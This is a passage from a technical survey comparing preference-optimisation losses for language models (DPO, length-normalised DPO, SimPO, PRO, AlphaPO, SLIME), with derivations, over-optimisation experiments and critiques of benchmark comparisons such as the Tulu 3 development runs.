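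The derivation is consistent with treating SimPO as LN-DPO with a uniform reference model, because over a finite set of responses, a policy's entropy equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution.

#### What failed online

If the entropy objective works offline, on fixed pairs, it might also work online, where the model generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. Çağatan and Akgün tested this on Reddit summaries with the same three sizes of Pythia. They used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response's reward with the average of the others. To stop the model from collecting entropy by writing more, they divided the bonus by length:

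$$r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\tau}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, all three models over-optimised quickly, whatever the value of $\tau$. With $10^{-7}$, the 1B and 6.9B models trained stably. The 1B model improved on its fine-tuned starting point, but it did about as well with no entropy bonus at all. The 2.8B model over-optimised even at $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and never beat its starting point, although ordinary KL-penalised training worked for it at $10^{-6}$.

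Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty contains the reference model's log-probability, so it penalises text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Suppose the policy produces text with an average log-probability of −3 per token, and the reference model gives the same text −8. A KL penalty then subtracts $5\beta$ per token from the objective, while the entropy bonus adds $3\tau$ for the response. The bonus grows as the text becomes less probable under the policy, and nothing pulls the policy back.

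In the failed runs, the entropy bonus rose during training. Reversing its sign, so that the objective penalised entropy, prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model at $10^{-6}$ but not in the 2.8B model, so entropy isn't the whole cause. Each configuration ran only once, which makes the odd failure of the middle-sized model hard to interpret.

This objective divided by length throughout, which kept the bonus from favouring long responses but did not stop the policy from drifting.

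#### Why SimPO can still work offline

SimPO trains on fixed responses, so training never rewards strange text the model has just generated. Developers also usually train for one epoch at a low learning rate, and the policy can stay close to its starting point, as it did in Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison with DPO.

Like Zhao and colleagues, Çağatan and Akgün see SimPO's margin as a substitute for the reference model. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses stayed in a fairly narrow range, so a constant could replace it. But they plotted batch averages, which hide the variation between pairs that a constant margin loses.

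The simulation by Rafailov and colleagues showed that fixed data offers only partial protection. Çağatan and Akgün saw extreme falls in likelihood with large margins and high learning rates. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation offline.

### Other ways to control the level

Three further methods change the loss itself. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, split DPO's loss in two. For a single pair with reward difference $\Delta$, the split is

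$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta + \Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)\Big]$$

The first part pushes the two responses apart with constant force. The bracketed term counteracts this push and is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. It doesn't depend on which response the label favours, so it can apply to any pair of responses, even unlabelled ones. DPO applies it only to the labelled pair, and Guo and colleagues identify this shortcut as the reason the loss can't detect when the likelihoods of both responses fall together.

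Their method, PRO, adds a "hyper response" that stands for everything outside the pair. Its probability is one minus the combined probability of the two labelled responses, so it takes almost no extra computation. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the probabilities of A and B both halve, to 0.2 and 0.15. Their log-ratios still match, but C's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.65. A's log-ratio is now 1.47 below C's, and the bracket reflects this difference.

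With real responses, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one both before and after training, so its implicit reward stays near zero. Comparing a labelled response with the hyper response therefore amounts to comparing it with the reference model. This makes PRO's extra comparisons an absolute term with the same anchor as APO-zero, but their pull does not weaken as the reward moves away from zero, whereas APO-zero's does.

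Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, keep SimPO's structure and change the shape of the reward:

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - p_y^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where $p_y$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's $\beta\log p_y$. The loss still depends only on the difference between two rewards, so AlphaPO has no absolute term.

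SLIME, the method in *SLIME*, has neither a reference model nor a logistic loss. Its first term is a supervised loss on the chosen response. The second penalises the model when tokens in the rejected response become too improbable:

$$\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t \in y_l}\Big[\log\big(1 + e^{-\log\pi_\theta(t) - \delta}\big)^{2.5}\Big], \qquad \delta = 1.25$$

The first two terms are absolute. They compare each response separately with fixed levels and use no reference model. The third widens the gap in average log-probability and has no effect once the gap reaches 1.5.

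These losses behave differently when the chosen and rejected responses become less likely by the same proportion. Suppose the geometric-mean token probability falls by a fifth for both, from its reference value of 0.5 to 0.4 for the chosen response and from 0.4 to 0.32 for the rejected one. For simplicity, assume that the responses have equal length and that every token has its response's mean probability.

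| Loss | Effect of the common fall | Absolute term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, LN-DPO, SimPO | None | No |
| N-DPO, N-SimPO (λ = 0.1) | Loss rises by 0.005 | Yes, on the pair's total |
| PRO | Penalty rises, more so for long responses | Yes, on each response |
| AlphaPO (α = 0.25) | Reward difference grows by 6%, so the loss falls | No |
| SLIME | Loss rises by 0.034 | Yes, on each response |

AlphaPO with a positive $\alpha$ thus slightly favours both likelihoods falling together, whereas Gupta and colleagues attribute its benefit to less aggressive displacement, arguing that the gradient vanishes for pairs already in the right order. That holds for large $\alpha$, but in their own numerical example of such a pair, the gradient rises from 1.26 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.63 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and becomes negligible only at $\alpha = 2$. In training, too, values of $\alpha$ far from zero limited displacement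 most, but they produced poor models.

With $\alpha = 0.25$, AlphaPO's length-controlled win rate was about 3.3 points higher than SimPO's on both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On Gemma 2 9B, where $\alpha = 0.1$ worked best, the two were nearly equal. AlphaPO's final KL divergence on Llama was slightly higher than SimPO's. The reward's shape may well help, but control of displacement is not a convincing explanation of why.

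PRO has better evidence on over-optimisation. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia 6.9B on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dialogues with $\beta = 0.1$. Under DPO, responses grew sharply longer and the win rate fell during training, while under PRO both stayed close to their first measured values. PRO sums its rewards over tokens, so an absolute term can apparently keep responses from growing sharply longer without averaging. On Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback, PRO's length-controlled win rate was 20.2%, against 18.4% for DPO, each with its best $\beta$.

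The evidence for SLIME comes from three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights. SLIME scored highest of the three preference losses on MT-Bench for every model, for example 6.15 on Gemma 3 4B, against 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, DPO did better than SLIME with Llama 3.2 3B, at 11.1% against 9.7%. SimPO dropped to 0.7% with Gemma, which *SLIME* attributes to unlearning of the chosen responses. But the comparison used one fixed setting per method, so a badly chosen margin or coefficient could also be responsible.

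Removing the supervised term hurt SLIME more than any other change, lowering its MT-Bench score on Gemma from 6.15 to 5.21. By contrast, when Im and colleagues added a supervised loss to DPO, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell to 4.1%, far below its starting value. SLIME used base models fine-tuned only briefly on part of UltraFeedback, so they probably had more to learn from imitating its chosen responses than an instruct model does.

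## Benchmark comparisons of the variants

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings that Meng and colleagues first tested in 2024. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 3.8 to 6.4 points higher. Later comparisons differ on how much of this lead comes from dividing by token count. In some of them, length-normalised DPO did better than SimPO.

### SimPO against DPO

The table gives win rates in percent and average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics. Meng and colleagues added the experiments in the last two rows after the first release.

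| Setting | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), DPO | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Six tests, DPO | Six tests, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 59.2 | 59.3 |
| Mistral instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 | 63.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
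| Llama 3 instruct, relabelled data | 48.2 | 53.7 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | 67.8 | 72.4 | 58.9 | 59.1 | – | – |

SimPO's lead over DPO is consistent on AlpacaEval 2 but ranges from 0.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. On the six tests, the two losses differed by no more than about 0.6 points in the original four settings, and DPO was slightly ahead in three of them. With the relabelled data, both had a raw win rate of 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of loss matters less when the starting model is strong and the preference data are good.

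The Gemma model trained with SimPO ranked 25th in Chatbot Arena, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. This shows that people liked the SimPO version, but the DPO version was not ranked.

The listed search ranges allow 48 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and margin for SimPO, but only 12 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO. If the runs' scores had differed only by random error with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.7 points on average, which is too little to explain SimPO's lead. The range of $\beta$ searched for DPO is a more serious problem. It included no value below 0.01, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found no method clearly better than DPO, sometimes got their best DPO results with smaller values.

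### Taking SimPO apart

SimPO averages over tokens, drops the reference model and adds a margin. In July 2024, Meng and colleagues added an appendix that separately tested DPO with averaging and DPO with the margin. These results and their earlier test of SimPO without a margin make it possible to compare the methods step by step for the two Mistral models.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), base | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), instruct | Arena-Hard, base | Arena-Hard, instruct |
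|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| LN-DPO (averaging added) | 21.0 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 (reference model removed) | 16.8 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| SimPO (margin added) | 21.5 | 32.1 | 16.6 | 21.0 |

For the base model, averaging alone accounts for 5.9 of SimPO's 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the reference model then lowers the score by 4.2 points, and adding the margin raises it by more than that. This is consistent with the view of Zhao and colleagues that the margin acts as a substitute for the reference model.

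The pattern differs for the instruct model, where averaging lowers the win rate by 5.1 points, removing the reference model raises it by 9.2, and the margin adds little. SimPO's lead in this setting therefore can't come from averaging alone.

These differences depend on the order of the steps. With the margin and no reference model, averaging over tokens adds 9.6 points for the base model and 13.0 for the instruct model.

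### The development runs for Tulu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared several losses before choosing one for their models. They started from an early fine-tuned checkpoint, trained on UltraFeedback and averaged the results over about a dozen benchmarks, of which AlpacaEval 2 is only one. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and safety.

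| Method | Learning rate | β | Margin / β | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | – | – | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 0.3 | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | – | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0325 | – | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | – | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |
| LN-DPO | 10⁻⁷ | 5 | – | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
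| LN-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | – | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| LN-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | – | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
| LN-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | – | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| LN-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | – | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| LN-DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | – | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |

Only LN-DPO beat the starting checkpoint, so Lambert and colleagues tuned it further and used it for the final models. But LN-DPO had six runs, compared with one for DPO and two for SimPO, and only two of the six beat the checkpoint. The six runs average 54.1, which is below the score of the single DPO run.

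The fairest comparison with DPO uses the four LN-DPO runs with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. They scored from 46.8 to 55.7, against 55.2 for DPO. The highest-scoring run overall trained for one epoch instead of three, which raised the score by 3.9 points at the same $\beta$. Lambert and colleagues did not train DPO for one epoch, so DPO might have gained as much.

SimPO's low scores are also hard to interpret. Its batches were four times as large as those for LN-DPO, so it had a quarter as many updates per epoch. The choice of benchmarks probably lowered its scores as well, because mathematics counts for more than chat in the Tulu 3 suite. In Meng and colleagues' own experiment with the Llama 3 base model, SimPO lowered the GSM8K score from 46.3% to 31.5%.

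For the final 8-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues kept $\beta = 5$, one epoch and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but raised the batch size to 128. The 70-billion-parameter version used a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

### SimPO against length-normalised DPO

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn from pairs whose responses both come from weaker models. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses, and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. They trained the fine-tuned Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using what their main text calls DPO and, as a check, SimPO.

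According to an appendix to the paper, all of its DPO training was length-normalised. Both losses therefore average over tokens, so the comparison tests the effects of the reference model and the margin.

| | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2 | 12.2 | 61.7 |
| LN-DPO | 63.4 | 36.1 | 66.1 |
| SimPO | 62.4 | 28.4 | 65.8 |

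LN-DPO leads SimPO by one point overall, and 70% of that lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other ten benchmarks, LN-DPO leads by 0.3 points, and SimPO is ahead on four. The search over settings was similar in size for both losses, but Geng and colleagues then took the best of five random seeds for LN-DPO and describe no such step for SimPO. Choosing the best seed could easily account for the 0.3-point lead.

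The 7.7-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to dismiss, and it is in the opposite direction to the results of Meng and colleagues, whose SimPO models scored 0.5 and 10.4 points higher than their LN-DPO models. The data may explain the gap, though nobody has tested this. Geng and colleagues suspect that some rejected responses repeat the same tokens until they reach the length limit. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a high average log-probability from the start. SimPO would then give such pairs a large weight for much of training, while LN-DPO starts every pair at the same weight.

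Later open recipes have mostly stayed with LN-DPO. Olmo 3, from the same institute as Tulu 3, uses it on pairs much like those of Geng and colleagues. Limite 1B also uses it, and LFM2 includes it in a larger family of losses. Developers get good models with LN-DPO, but we can't tell from a finished model what another loss would have achieved with the same data.

### RainbowPO with and without averaging

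When Zhao and colleagues added single components to DPO, averaging gave the largest gain. They also removed components from the finished RainbowPO method. The table shows the resulting changes in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 3 70B.

| Removed from RainbowPO | GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | Llama 3 70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
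| Averaging over tokens | −6.0 | −5.5 | −6.5 | −1.7 |
| Contextual scaling | −3.1 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Mixed reference policy | −1.1 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Averaging is the only component whose removal lowered all four scores. Removing it from RainbowPO also had a larger effect than adding it to plain DPO, which suggests it works well with the other components. However, Zhao and colleagues found RainbowPO's settings by adding components one at a time, starting with averaging, so the remaining settings may suit a loss that averages.

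Their own baselines show how much tuning matters. After one epoch, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 10.0 points higher than DPO's. After three epochs and further tuning of both, the gap was 4.8 points. With the better-tuned DPO model, LN-DPO's lead over DPO in the mean of the four scores also fell, from 1.8 points to 0.3. DPO's answers were still 18% longer, at 2,284 characters against 1,942.

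### Why the rankings differ

Meng and colleagues attribute their mixed results with LN-DPO to length bias, which was strong only in the base model's training pairs. But only the instruct model was trained on its own responses, so either difference could explain the results. Averaging helped when Zhao and colleagues trained on the model's own responses, so such data does not by itself make averaging harmful.

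Lambert and colleagues chose LN-DPO based on results on UltraFeedback but used it on a new dataset. According to Geng and colleagues, chosen responses in that dataset average 444 tokens and rejected ones 441. Length normalisation therefore has little average length bias to correct, though the lengths within individual pairs may still differ widely.

The choice of data can also matter more than the choice of loss. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 8B model on each of five preference datasets with a fixed LN-DPO recipe, its average over 14 benchmarks ranged from 50.2% to 54.0%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the range was 57.0% to 59.6%. By comparison, the best LN-DPO run for Tulu 3 was only 2.1 points above the DPO run.

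Hyperparameters that work well on one dataset may work poorly on another. For the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, lowering the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ raised the average score by 3.2 points on one mixture of preference data and lowered it by 1.6 on another. A comparison with only one or two runs per loss can't show whether a gap of this size comes from the loss or from the hyperparameters.

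Chat and mathematics benchmarks can rank the same two losses in opposite orders. When Meng and colleagues added a supervised loss to SimPO on the relabelled Llama 3 data, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, but the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%. Preserving what the model could already do helps on a broad suite of benchmarks, while gains on AlpacaEval 2 come mainly from changing the model's style of answering.

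Results also differ by judge. In the three-epoch comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SimPO led DPO in length-controlled win rate by 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and by 0.8 with Llama 3 70B. In raw win rate, SimPO led by 0.6 points with GPT-4 Turbo, but DPO led by 1.7 with Llama 3 70B. All four comparisons used the same models, and DPO's answers were 24% longer than SimPO's.

CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard for Mistral instruct, 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suggest that CPO's longer answers may have helped, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the order could also be due to chance.

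A judge's preference for length can also enter through the training labels. When Geng and colleagues replaced their labels with ones from GPT-4o, the trained model's answers became about 200 characters longer and its AlpacaEval 2 score fell. They attribute the lower score to the benchmark's length correction. The new labels made answers longer even though the loss averaged over tokens in both cases.

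### Which comparisons isolate the division by length

The table sorts the main comparisons by what changes in the loss. Positive results favour the second loss named.

| Source | Losses compared | Parts that change | Result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | DPO and LN-DPO | Averaging | +5.9 and −5.1, length-controlled win rate |
| Zhao and colleagues | DPO and LN-DPO | Averaging | +1.8, or +0.3 after more tuning of DPO, mean of four win rates |
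| Lambert and colleagues, matched runs | DPO and LN-DPO | Averaging | −8.4 to +0.5, broad suite |
| Meng and colleagues, original settings | DPO and SimPO | Averaging, reference model, margin | +3.8 to +6.4, length-controlled win rate |
| Geng and colleagues | LN-DPO and SimPO | Reference model, margin | −1.0, broad suite |

Even the first three comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of averaging, because averaging also changes the effective scale of $\beta$. Each loss needs its own search for $\beta$, with the same number of epochs and a similar number of runs. Ahrabian and colleagues came closest to this design, and their best LN-DPO and DPO models performed almost equally well in direct comparison.
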